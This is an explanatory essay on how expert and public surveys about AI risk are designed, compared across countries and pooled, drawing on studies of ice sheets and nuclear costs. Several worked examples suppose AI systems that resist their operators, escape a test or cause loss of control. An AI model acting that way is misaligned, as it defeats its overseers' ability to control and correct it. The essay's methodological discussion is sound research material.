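Many people who build AI systems have never studied the arguments that these systems could be dangerous. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

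Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The contrast was larger for "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

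Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Joining a group of AI safety researchers could also make someone both more familiar with the vocabulary and more worried.

A handful of people could also account for most of the correlation. All nine published averages for the safety researchers are multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so apparently only seven of them rated these statements. They were far less likely than others to call the risks overstated. Based on the averages, the correlation between being a safety researcher and agreeing that the risks are overstated is about −0.4. If being a safety researcher has a correlation of 0.5 with familiarity, which is a guess, this would produce a correlation of −0.2 (0.5 × −0.4)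 between familiarity and agreement, even if familiarity made no difference among the academics or among the industry staff.

Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported the survey. A group this small, recruited mainly through one programme, may not be typical of safety researchers in general.

Field also ran an experiment to test whether reading about risks changes people's minds. Respondents read one of four texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Responses shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence that reading doesn't change minds, because just 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text, and each had spent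 less than five minutes reading. A course lasting several weeks might have a larger effect. Researchers could test this by offering places at random and surveying everyone again a year later.

### Do AI researchers know the answer?

Some critics think surveys shouldn't ask AI researchers for such probabilities at all. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that the survey by Grace and colleagues treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also think its focus on probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In the planner's scenarios, for example, a person who trains language models may know no more than anyone else about how fast engineers can restart a power grid or how people behave in an epidemic.

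O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked researchers to describe in their own words what worried them most about AI. They emailed almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

That last figure depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), so an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" didn't count towards existential risk. Adding these categories to existential risk gives 12%, or less if some answers fell into several of them. Combining malicious use and misuse in the same way gives up to 20.5%, so misuse would still be more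 common, but by less than a factor of two instead of six.

A planner can accept much of the objection and still ask for probabilities. She has to divide the $90 million somehow, so the experts' estimates only need to be better than whatever she would use without them. On the tournament's short-run questions, both experts and superforecasters were substantially more accurate than educated members of the public. Researchers can also ask for probabilities without hiding disagreement, by publishing all the answers instead of just a median.

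The same results support O'Donovan and colleagues to some extent, because the experts did no better than the superforecasters, who were generalists. If specialised knowledge gave people a clear view of the future, the experts should have done better.

The planner could split the question so that each group of specialists estimates only the part it knows about. She could ask AI researchers how likely it is that, within five years, AI systems will be running financial infrastructure and able to resist their operators. She could then ask people who run financial infrastructure how likely a $100 billion loss would be in that case. If the answers were 20% and 10%, the chance of a disaster arising in this way would be 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

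### What employers change

The classic evidence that employers matter comes from toxicology. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology about the dangers of chemicals. Although they had all trained in the same science, toxicologists in industry tended to see chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did.

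It isn't obvious why people who work for chemical companies are less worried about chemicals. The companies may attract people who were already relaxed about them, or staff may adopt their employer's views. Staff may also know more about how factories handle the substances. Some AI companies recruit people who are especially worried about AI, so working for an AI company could be associated with either higher or lower estimates of the risk.

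Field's survey gives weak evidence of the pattern seen among toxicologists. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI averaged 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. But the industry averages are consistent with a group of just 14 people, and if the group was that small, chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.3 between industry and academia. The industry staff also agreed less than the academics that safety work wastes time (1.86 against 2.29), which is hard to explain by company interests alone.

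O'Donovan and colleagues have a much larger sample, although 77% of it worked in universities or research organisations. Researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They almost never named environmental damage as their main worry, while 2% of university researchers did. We would expect both results if people defend their employers. But company researchers were also more likely to worry about jobs (9% against 7%) and about hype (7% against 4%), two subjects on which AI companies often face criticism.

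A question about training data is a better test, because companies have a direct financial interest in the answer. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their work. Of the academics, 47% said yes, compared with 43% of the industry researchers. If employers strongly influenced their staff's opinions, the gap should have been bigger.

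The researchers' main worries varied more with their beliefs about the future of AI than with their employers. Among those who considered artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level AI) inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

None of this evidence is equivalent to the toxicology study. Neither survey asked company staff, academics and officials for the probability of the same AI disasters, and officials hardly appear in the results. A planner who wants to correct for the influence of experts' employers therefore has little basis for choosing the size, or even the direction, of the correction. She can at least recruit experts from several kinds of employer and record where each one works.

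### Experts and the public

Groups can rank risks in nearly the same order and still disagree about how large they are. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, researchers asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about the same 18 risks in October 2023. Both groups considered disasters such as the collapse of civilisation less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging. Yet the voters gave higher ratings than the experts for both likelihood and impact. (The experts came from around the world, and only 1.5% of the 8,000 whom the researchers emailed took part, so nationality and self-selection may explain some of the difference.)

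Brauner, Glawe and colleagues come closer to a comparison within one country in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025). They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic experts, 77 of whom were from Germany, to rate short statements about AI in ten years' time. Across the 71 statements, the two groups' average ratings of likelihood correlated at 0.73, and their ratings of how good or bad each development would be correlated at 0.86.

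A high correlation doesn't mean that two groups would divide a budget in the same way. In this example, the planner's experts give their original answers, while two other groups give answers that correlate perfectly with them:

| Answers | Grid attack | Pathogen | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10% → $10 million | 1% → $40 million | 2% → $40 million |
| Every chance doubled | 20% → $10 million | 2% → $40 million | 4% → $40 million |
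| Five points added to each | 15% → $3 million | 6% → $55 million | 7% → $32 million |

Doubling every probability doesn't change how the money is divided, though it might justify a larger total. Adding five percentage points to every probability makes little difference for a likely event but multiplies the probability of a rare one, so most of the money moves to the pathogen scenario.

The German results look more like the last row than the one above it, at least for rare disasters. The public's likelihood ratings stayed closer to the middle of the scale than the experts', perhaps because people who know little about a subject avoid extreme answers. On a scale from −100% ("will not happen") to +100% ("will happen"), experts rated "AI destroys humanity" at −76% and the public rated it at −20%. For AI that humans can no longer control, the experts' average was −24% and the public's was +18%.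 Over all 71 statements, though, the experts considered the developments more likely than the public did.

The public doesn't always give higher risk estimates than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median member of the public put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 35%, compared with the experts' 62%. A planner who adjusted a public survey to match expert opinion would therefore have to lower the estimates for some scenarios and raise them for others, and would need experts' answers to know which.

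## When a gap between national groups is real

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, had 60 people from China and 52 from Germany rate short statements about what AI might do within ten years. On a scale from −100% (very bad) to +100% (very good), the Chinese average was about +20% and the German average about −12%. To infer that the two groups think differently about AI, we have to assume four things:

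1. The statements meant the same in both languages.
2. The samples contained similar kinds of people.
3. Both groups used the scale in the same way.
4. People said what they thought.

If one of these assumptions is false, comparing two groups' numbers can suggest a difference in beliefs that doesn't exist, or miss a real one. Brauner and colleagues surveyed ordinary people, but a planner makes the same assumptions when she compares groups of experts, such as the researchers trained in Asia and the rest, who expected human-level AI 11 years later.

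### One question in two languages

Native speakers translated the survey, but at least one statement, that AI "prefers certain groups of people", may still have changed its meaning. German respondents thought this likely (+63%) and bad (−56%), while Chinese respondents thought it unlikely (−23%) and mildly good (+21%). Perhaps the Germans had discrimination in mind and some of the Chinese thought of services adapted to elderly people. The difference could also be due to chance, since each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements and about 11 Germans and 13 Chinese rated this one.

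Researchers often check a translated questionnaire by back-translation. One translator puts the English questionnaire into Chinese, a second who hasn't seen the original puts it back into English, and the researchers compare the two English versions. This catches obvious mistakes, but it can miss a word that has a broader meaning in one language. For example, the first translator would render "AI safety" with *anquan*, which also means "security", and the second might well turn that back into "AI safety". The English versions would match even if Chinese readers had been thinking about hackers.

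Researchers can find such problems by asking a few experts in each country which events they counted. They can also randomly assign bilingual experts like Lin to one of the two versions. If those who read the Chinese version give clearly higher estimates, the language is probably the cause, because random assignment makes the two groups similar.

When a survey has several questions about one attitude, analysts can also test for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same attitude tend to give the same answers whichever country they come from. A simple model of one question is

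answer = *a* + *b* × worry,

where *a* is the typical answer of somebody who isn't worried at all, and *b* is how much the answer rises with each unit of worry. Analysts check whether the same questions go together in both countries, then whether each question has the same *b*, and then whether it has the same *a*. They can compare national averages safely only if all three hold. If a translator chose a stronger word and so raised *a* in one country, that country's average would be higher even if nobody there worried more.

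Suppose a survey has five questions about AI risk, and experts in one country score 0.3 points higher than experts in another on four of them and 1.4 points higher on the fifth. The fifth question probably has a problem, and the analyst can drop it. But this test only compares the questions with each other, so if something other than worry raised the answers to all five by 0.3, the result would look exactly like a real difference. The test also usually needs a few hundred people per country, which is more than most expert panels have.

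### Different mixes of people

Brauner and colleagues recruited through their personal networks, and a Chinese graduate candidate passed the survey on to friends, colleagues and family. The resulting Chinese sample included 41 women, and the German one 21. Twenty-two of the Chinese respondents had a master's degree or a doctorate, compared with five of the Germans. The researchers found no significant link between respondents' characteristics and their ratings, but acknowledge that the samples were too small to rule one out.

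In expert panels, profession can cause the same trouble. Suppose that in two countries, safety researchers put the chance of losing control at 10% and officials put it at 2%. One country's panel is 80% researchers and the other's is 20% researchers:

- 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%
- 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The whole gap comes from the panels' different mixes of researchers and officials, because members of each profession agree across the two panels. Our planner would still give the loss-of-control scenario $69 million if she used the first panel and $53 million if she used the second.

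She can remove the gap by reweighting both panels to the same mix. If the mix is half researchers and half officials, for instance, both averages become 6%. On the first panel, each researcher then counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a person and each official as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 people.

The choice of mix changes the national gap if professions differ more in one country than in the other. If officials in the second country said 6% instead of 2%, the gap would be zero among researchers, four points among officials, and two points in the half-and-half mix. The planner would learn more from the separate figures for each profession than from any single gap.

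Reweighting works badly on small panels. Suppose the first panel has 20 people, four of them officials, and one official answers 22% instead of 2%. The plain average rises by one point, but the reweighted average rises by 2.5 points because that official now counts two and a half times as much. Even without an odd answer, the reweighted panel is only about as precise as an ordinary panel of 13. A panel with no officials can't be reweighted this way.

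Multilevel models handle many countries and professions together. An analyst treats each answer as an overall average plus an adjustment for country, an adjustment for profession, and a remainder peculiar to the expert. She also assumes that the countries' adjustments come from a common spread, so she pulls a country with few experts towards the overall average. In the simplest version, she multiplies the country's observed distance from that average by

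*B* / (*B* + *V*/*n*),

where *B* is the variance between countries, *V* is the variance among experts within a country, and *n* is the number of experts from that country.

If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points among countries' true averages and 10 among experts within a country, then *B* is 4 and *V* is 100. For a country with five experts, the multiplier is 4/24, or one sixth. If those experts average six points above everyone else, the estimated gap is one point. With 100 experts, the multiplier would be 0.8 and the estimated gap would be 4.8 points.

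This keeps the planner from overreacting to five people, but it doesn't show what the country's other experts think. On the panel that Saeri and colleagues recruited, probably only a handful of Asian experts rated any given risk. Dividing so few people by country and profession would leave many groups with one person or none. A model also can't separate the effects of country and profession if everyone from one country is a researcher and everyone from the other is an official. And data from only two countries provide almost no information about *B*, so the analyst largely has to assume its value.

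### Habits with rating scales

Some people readily choose the ends of a scale, others stay near the middle, and some tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Survey researchers call these habits response styles, and they have often found that respondents in China and Japan choose the middle more than Americans do.

Suppose experts in one country rate the planner's scenarios 5, 3 and 1, and experts in another rate them 4, 3 and 2. The order is the same, and the second group may simply avoid extremes. When the planner divides the ratings by their sum, though, she gets different weights:

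| Scenario | First group | Weight | Budget | Second group | Weight | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid attack | 5 | 0.56 | $50 million | 4 | 0.44 | $40 million |
| Pathogen | 3 | 0.33 | $30 million | 3 | 0.33 | $30 million |
| Loss of control | 1 | 0.11 | $10 million | 2 | 0.22 | $20 million |

A habit of avoiding extremes has doubled the budget for the last scenario.

Researchers can check whether groups use a rating scale differently with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions that everyone rates on the same scale as the real question. For a scale of likelihood, one vignette might be "someone rolls two dice and gets a double six", which has a chance of about 3%. Suppose the first group rates loss of control 1 and the second rates it 2. If they also rate the double six 1 and 2 respectively, each group has given both events the same rating, and the gap between the groups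 probably comes from how they use the scale. If both groups rate the double six 1, the second group seems to think loss of control is likelier than the first group does.

Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in a 2004 study that asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in politics. The raw ratings suggested that the Chinese had more. After the researchers corrected the ratings using vignettes about people with different amounts of influence, the results suggested that the Mexicans had more.

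Vignettes work only if all experts understand them the same way and each expert uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the real question. Dice are the same everywhere, but experts might rate a dice roll more mechanically than an AI disaster. A vignette about a computer failure would be closer to the subject, but experts might disagree about how likely the failure is.

Asking for probabilities removes part of the problem, since 5% is the same number in every country. But some people say 50% to mean they have no idea, and others never go below 1%. Researchers can use questions with known answers to check whether one group is generally more overconfident than the other.

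Scale habits can't easily explain the gap that Brauner and colleagues found. Someone who prefers the middle of the scale gives answers closer to zero, but the two countries' averages were on opposite sides of zero. A habit of choosing high numbers would have raised the Chinese ratings of both risk and benefit, but Chinese participants rated the risks lower than the Germans did (4% against 18%) and the benefits higher (22% against 7%). The other three explanations remain possible, and so does a real gap.

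### Pressure on what people say

Officials whose government promotes AI may not want to write down that it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and neither may AI company employees who own shares in their company. Safety researchers may face the opposite pressure, because it's easier to raise money for a problem that sounds urgent. If ten officials all privately believe 10%, but half of them give their government's preferred answer of 2%, their average will be 6%. The gap between them and officials in another country who openly say 10% would then look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

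Anonymity helps people who fear that an employer or colleague will read their answers, if they trust the promise. It does little for an expert who suspects that somebody monitors the website, or who belongs to a very small national group. It also can't release company staff from a duty to keep test results secret, or bring back people who refused to take part. Some people have repeated an official position for so long that they now believe it, so their answers are candid and anonymity wouldn't change them.

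Another method is the list experiment, in which no expert has to reveal a view on the sensitive question. Half the experts see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus the sensitive one, such as "the chance of losing control within five years is above 5%". If the first half agree with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.8, about 40% of the experts agree with the sensitive statement.

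In a 2019 study of the Chinese public, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found that support for the government was about 25 percentage points lower in list experiments than when they asked directly. AI risk is presumably a less sensitive subject, but respondents may still feel some pressure when asked about it directly.

This method also needs many experts. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9 and each half has 20 experts, the margin of error on the 40% is about 56 percentage points either way, too wide to be useful. With 500 experts in each half, it falls to about 11 points. Even then, the method estimates only the share of experts who give a probability above 5%, and the planner needs the average probability.

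### Real disagreement

If a gap remains after these checks, the two groups may have different information. Experts in one country might have seen an accident up close, or worked with systems that foreigners can't test. Researchers can show each group the other's evidence and ask again. If the gap closes, the difference in information probably caused it.

Experts may also expect different things from their own governments. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of losing control is 1% if the government requires strong safeguards and 5% if it doesn't. Experts in one country think there is a 75% chance that their government will require them, and experts in the other think 25%:

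- 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%
- 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 5% = 4%

The second answer would raise the planner's budget for loss of control from $40 million to $55 million, although the experts agree completely about the technology. If each group was thinking of a disaster in its own country, they don't disagree about politics either, because the two governments may really behave differently. The planner can find out where the groups differ by asking for the 1%, the 5% and the chance of safeguards separately, and by stating where the disaster happens.

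### Two panels on melting ice

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues made a roughly similar comparison in climate research for *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). In early 2018, they asked 13 experts at a workshop in Washington and nine at another near London the same questions about how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level.

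The researchers specified the amount of warming instead of asking what emissions would do. In a later reanalysis, *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) explain that this kept the answers from reflecting disagreements about how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Asking AI experts for the chance of disaster under a stated policy applies the same remedy.

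These were the panels' combined estimates for 2100, in centimetres beyond the trend of 2000–2010:

| Warming | Panel | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | European | 11 | 60 |
| 2 °C | American | 21 | 75 |
| 5 °C | European | 42 | 198 |
| 5 °C | American | 48 | 157 |

Bamber and colleagues describe this as "good general agreement", which is fair for the medians, given how unsure both panels were. It is less reassuring for somebody planning a sea wall for the worst case, because at 5 °C the European 95th percentile is 41 centimetres higher than the American one, even though the European median is lower. There is no consistent sign that one continent is more pessimistic.

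The agreement also depends on few people. Experts who had done well on 16 questions with known answers counted for more in the estimates, and only two Europeans and six Americans did well enough to have much influence. With so few, the panels' estimates could have come out closer together or further apart by luck.

Even specialists who read the same questions in the same language misunderstood them. The researchers removed the answers of one European, who had defined the processes differently, and one American, who had misread the baseline. Four of the 22 experts also counted all the ice flowing off the land, while the others left out ice that only replaces seawater and so doesn't raise the sea. This became clear only at the second workshop, and the researchers had to correct one influential expert's figures. If the misreading had been common on one panel and rare on the other, it would have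 looked like a disagreement between Europeans and Americans.

### Three panels on nuclear costs

*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) did find a gap between national groups. It combined the answers of 67 experts: 25 questioned in the United States by a Harvard team, 30 questioned in Europe by an Italian institute, and 12 from a study by Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The experts estimated the cost of building a reactor in 2030, excluding interest. Their median estimates ranged from $506 to $14,156 per kilowatt.

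The researchers used a regression to hold the type of employer, the type of reactor and the public research budget fixed. They report that Americans expected costs 22% lower than Europeans did, and that experts in industry expected costs about 32% higher than academics did. (Both are approximations from a logarithmic model. The exact figures are about 20% and 37%.)

The adjustment for employers was important because, if the American panel had consisted of academics and the European panel of industry staff, the same two effects would have combined into a gap of about 41%. A careless reader would have attributed the whole gap to the difference between Americans and Europeans.

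Díaz Anadón and colleagues suggest that Europeans were more pessimistic because Europe had built nuclear plants more recently and had seen them go over budget. If so, the gap came from a difference in information. But when 17 of the experts later met to discuss their reasons, only a few changed their estimates, and only slightly. Perhaps the experts already knew about the overruns and disagreed about whether the same would happen in America.

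The funding assumption also differed, because each panel took its own region's current research budget as the starting point. This probably explains little. The regression adjusted for the size of the budget, and by the experts' own estimates, doubling it would cut costs by only about 6%. (The published figure is 8%, which comes from applying a rule for small changes to a doubling.)

The evidence for a national difference is still weaker than it looks. One team questioned the Europeans and other teams questioned the Americans, so any effect of the team would look like an effect of nationality. The main model also treats the 393 estimates as independent, although each expert gave about six of them, which probably makes the result look too certain. Differences between individual experts mattered more than differences between groups. Country, employer, reactor type and research budget together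 explained about 23% of the variation in estimates, and adding a separate adjustment for each expert raised this to 62%.

Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues found no such gap in a later study of solar power, *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*. Neither nationality nor type of employer affected experts' central cost estimates. One possible reason is that solar panels sell on a world market, so experts everywhere see similar prices, while a nuclear plant is a local building project with local permits and delays.

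### Applying this to AI

If that explanation is right, AI experts in different countries should agree more about some parts of a scenario than about others. Researchers in Beijing and Boston can read the same papers and try many of the same models, so their views of what AI systems can do may be fairly close. They see much less of each other's regulators, power grids and company safety tests. A planner who asks experts only for the overall chance of a disaster can't tell which part of the scenario causes a gap between countries, so she should ask about each part separately.

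She should also find out how much two panels from the same country differ. Before a European study of nuclear accidents, the authorities in Brussels had two teams recruit separate experts and follow the same procedure, and Bamber and colleagues report that the results converged strongly. Panels on AI may be less consistent. The two human panels that estimated the success of AI-assisted malware differed by 16.6 points. If two American panels differ by that much on loss of control, a ten-point gap between an American and a Chinese panel is only weak evidence that nationality matters.

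The ice and nuclear studies are less helpful on language and candour. Both compared Americans with Europeans, and a glaciologist in either place can give a high estimate of melting without contradicting a national strategy. A Chinese official and an American company employee may find it harder to be frank about AI. Panels of such experts would need tests of translation and candour, which the ice and nuclear studies mostly did not need, and enough members for those tests to work.

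## Combining national groups into one set of weights

Experts from two countries may still give different weights after every check on translation, sampling and candour. The planner's table has only one column for the chance of each scenario, so she has to combine the two groups' answers or find a way to use both.

In this made-up example, two groups of AI experts have considered three cases that exclude each other. By 2050, a loss of control causes a catastrophe, deliberate misuse causes one, or neither happens. To keep things simple, everyone within a group agrees:

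| | Loss of control | Catastrophic misuse | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Group B | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

Group A has 79 of the panel's 100 experts. (Europeans and North Americans make up the same share of the experts whose region Saeri and colleagues list.)

### Three pooling rules

Linear pooling is a weighted average. If group A has weight *w*, and the groups give a scenario the probabilities *a* and *b*, the pooled probability is

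*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*.

Logarithmic pooling multiplies powers of the probabilities instead:

*a*^*w* × *b*^(1 − *w*).

The analyst then divides the result for each scenario by the total, so that they sum to 1. With equal weights, the formula gives the square root of 0.10 × 0.02 for loss of control, or 0.0447. The other two cases come to 0.2449 and 0.6899, for a total of 0.9796, and dividing by that total gives the last row of this table:

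| Rule | Weight of group A | Loss of control | Misuse | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 79% | 0.083 | 0.221 | 0.696 |
| Linear | 50% | 0.060 | 0.250 | 0.690 |
| Logarithmic | 79% | 0.072 | 0.221 | 0.706 |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 0.046 | 0.250 | 0.704 |

The rules give nearly the same result on misuse, where the groups' estimates are close. On loss of control, the low estimate has more influence in logarithmic pooling because that rule works with ratios. Linear pooling averages 2% and 10% to get 6%, which is three times group B's estimate but more than half of group A's. Logarithmic pooling gives the number that is as many times larger than 2% as it is smaller than 10%, which is about 4.5% before the final division. If group B lowered its estimate from 2% to 0.02%, the linear result would fall from 6% to 5%, but the logarithmic result would fall from 4.6% to about 0.5%. A single estimate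 of zero would make the logarithmic result zero regardless of the other estimates, so the rule works only if nobody answers zero.

Logarithmic pooling can give a scenario more weight than any of the experts did, and this can be sensible. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has an example with a monster under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second. Neither saw anything, and each leaves a 0.04% chance of having missed it. Together they have good evidence that it is under the third bed. Each expert gives that bed 49.98%, and so does linear pooling, while logarithmic pooling gives it about 95%.

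*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives a more general reason. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and each independent piece of evidence multiplies them by some factor. The logarithm of the odds therefore measures how much evidence an expert has. For a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling averages these logarithms, so an estimate very close to 100% would affect the average as much as one very close to zero.

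But a tiny probability can come from the wording of the question rather than from strong evidence, as in the survey that asked the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages. If the wording of one group's questionnaire led to tiny numbers, that group would dominate the result under logarithmic pooling.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real-world data. But researchers can score forecasts only after they know what happened, so they have little data on rare disasters, where the choice of method matters most. The two methods give similar results for everyday probabilities. For answers of 20% and 40%, linear pooling gives 30% and logarithmic pooling gives 29%. For answers of 0.1% and 10%, linear pooling gives 5% and logarithmic pooling gives 1%.

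The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. In the example, it is group A's answer, because A has more than half of the experts. Everyone in group B could change their answer without affecting the median.

Medians taken scenario by scenario also need not sum to 1. If a third expert who answered 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 joined one expert from each group, the medians would be 0.05, 0.20 and 0.70, which sum to 0.95. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) presents a theorem that explains why this can't be avoided. When there are three or more outcomes, only linear pooling can treat each event separately, preserve any answer that everybody shares, and always produce proper probabilities.

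### New evidence and new scenarios

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling. (Lohn describes this property as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter, which is a different thing.)

Say that an AI system escapes from a test in 2030, and both groups agree that this is ten times as likely if the world is heading for a loss-of-control catastrophe as it is otherwise. Each group multiplies its probability for loss of control by ten and rescales. Group A's rises from 10% to 53%, and group B's from 2% to 17%. With equal weights, the pooled probability of loss of control is now:

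| Rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 35% | 39% |
| Logarithmic | 32% | 32% |

The two linear figures differ because the escape surprised group A less than group B. Updating the pooled probabilities in effect credits A for this by raising its weight from 50% to 62%, while updating each group's probabilities before pooling leaves the weight at 50%. Dietrich and List point out that anyone who controls when the evidence comes out can therefore influence the result.

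Logarithmic pooling has a different problem, which is that splitting a scenario in two can change the total probability. This never happens with linear pooling. Groups A and B put the chance of a catastrophe of either kind at 30% and 32%. If the planner merges the two kinds before pooling, the logarithmic rule gives 31%. If she pools them separately and then adds the results, she gets 29.6%, which is lower than either group's estimate.

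*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a proof that no formula passes both tests, except one that copies a single expert and so hardly counts as pooling. It also cites statisticians who doubt that either test matters, because a pooled opinion doesn't belong to any one person and need not behave like a person's beliefs. That seems right in principle, but the planner will still have to use the pooled number. She has some reason to prefer the logarithmic rule if she expects to update that number as evidence comes in, but linear pooling is safer if she keeps splitting and merging scenarios.

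### Counting experts, countries or people

In the example, changing the weight from 79% to 50% shifts the probability of loss of control about twice as much as switching between the rules does. Dietrich and List distinguish two aims that could justify a choice of weights. One is to represent individuals' opinions fairly, and the other is to estimate the truth as accurately as possible.

Giving every expert the same weight makes sense if each one brings independent information. A group of 79 should then count for more than a group of 21. But the number of experts from a country may depend mostly on whom the researchers knew and who answered their emails. Recruiting more experts by sending another hundred invitations to one group's countries would raise that group's weight, even if the new experts had read the same papers as the old ones.

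Giving each country equal weight treats countries as parties with an equal right to be heard, as many international bodies do. The argument for this is fairness, and it suits a plan that several governments must accept. But it makes the result depend heavily on the few experts in B, each of whom counts almost four times as much as an expert in A. The result also depends on how the planner groups countries. If group A consists of North America and Europe and the planner counts them separately, B's share drops from a half to a third, and the linear figure for loss of control rises from 6% to 7.3%.

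**By population.** A planner might instead weight each country by its population, because everyone who could die in a catastrophe has an equal stake. If four times as many people live in group B's countries as in A's, the linear result for loss of control is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. But a country's population has no bearing on what its experts know about AI. Nobody elected those experts, and they may disagree with their own public. The planner can better respect people's equal stake by counting every death the same in the "loss" column, wherever it happens.

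**Weighting by record** aims for accuracy by giving more weight to experts who have done better on questions with known answers, whatever their country. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of how people catch diseases from food, defends this approach. Its purpose was to get accurate and informative estimates, not to describe a group of experts, so it mattered less that only 72 of the 299 people approached took part. However, a good record on one kind of question may be a poor guide to accuracy on another.

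### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way of weighting experts by their track record is the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains it in detail.

Experts answer test questions alongside the ones the planner cares about. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts shouldn't know them. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. She might say that the number of serious cyberattacks on hospitals last year has a 5% chance of being below 20, a 50% chance of being below 60, and a 95% chance of being below 200.

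The *calibration score* measures how well these percentages match the outcomes. If they are right, 5% of the true values should fall below her lowest number in the long run, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above her highest number. The analyst computes

2*M* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals,

where *M* is the number of test questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and *p* is the share that should have. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With ten questions, the formula gives:

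| True values in each interval, from lowest to highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

The last expert's ranges were far too narrow, and six of the ten true values fell outside them. The second expert's ranges may have been too wide, but ten questions are too few to tell. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into the difference between two high scores, partly because the formula is only approximate with so few questions.

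The *information score* is higher when an expert's answers are more precise. It measures how far the answers are from spreading the probability evenly over all possible values. For a percentage between 0 and 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. If one expert scores 0.5 on calibration and 1 on information, and another scores 0.02 and 2, their products are 0.5 and 0.04. The first expert therefore gets 93% of the weight, and the second gets 7% even though her information score is twice as high. Experts whose calibration score falls below a *cut-off* get no weight. Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the test questions.

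Performance weighting has a decent record outside AI. Hanea and Nane looked at 63 studies with at least ten test questions each. Performance weights gave clearly better calibrated results than a plain average in 51% of them, and clearly worse in 8%. The results were also more informative in the vast majority. These comparisons favor performance weights, because analysts scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. On questions held back from the weighting, performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies.

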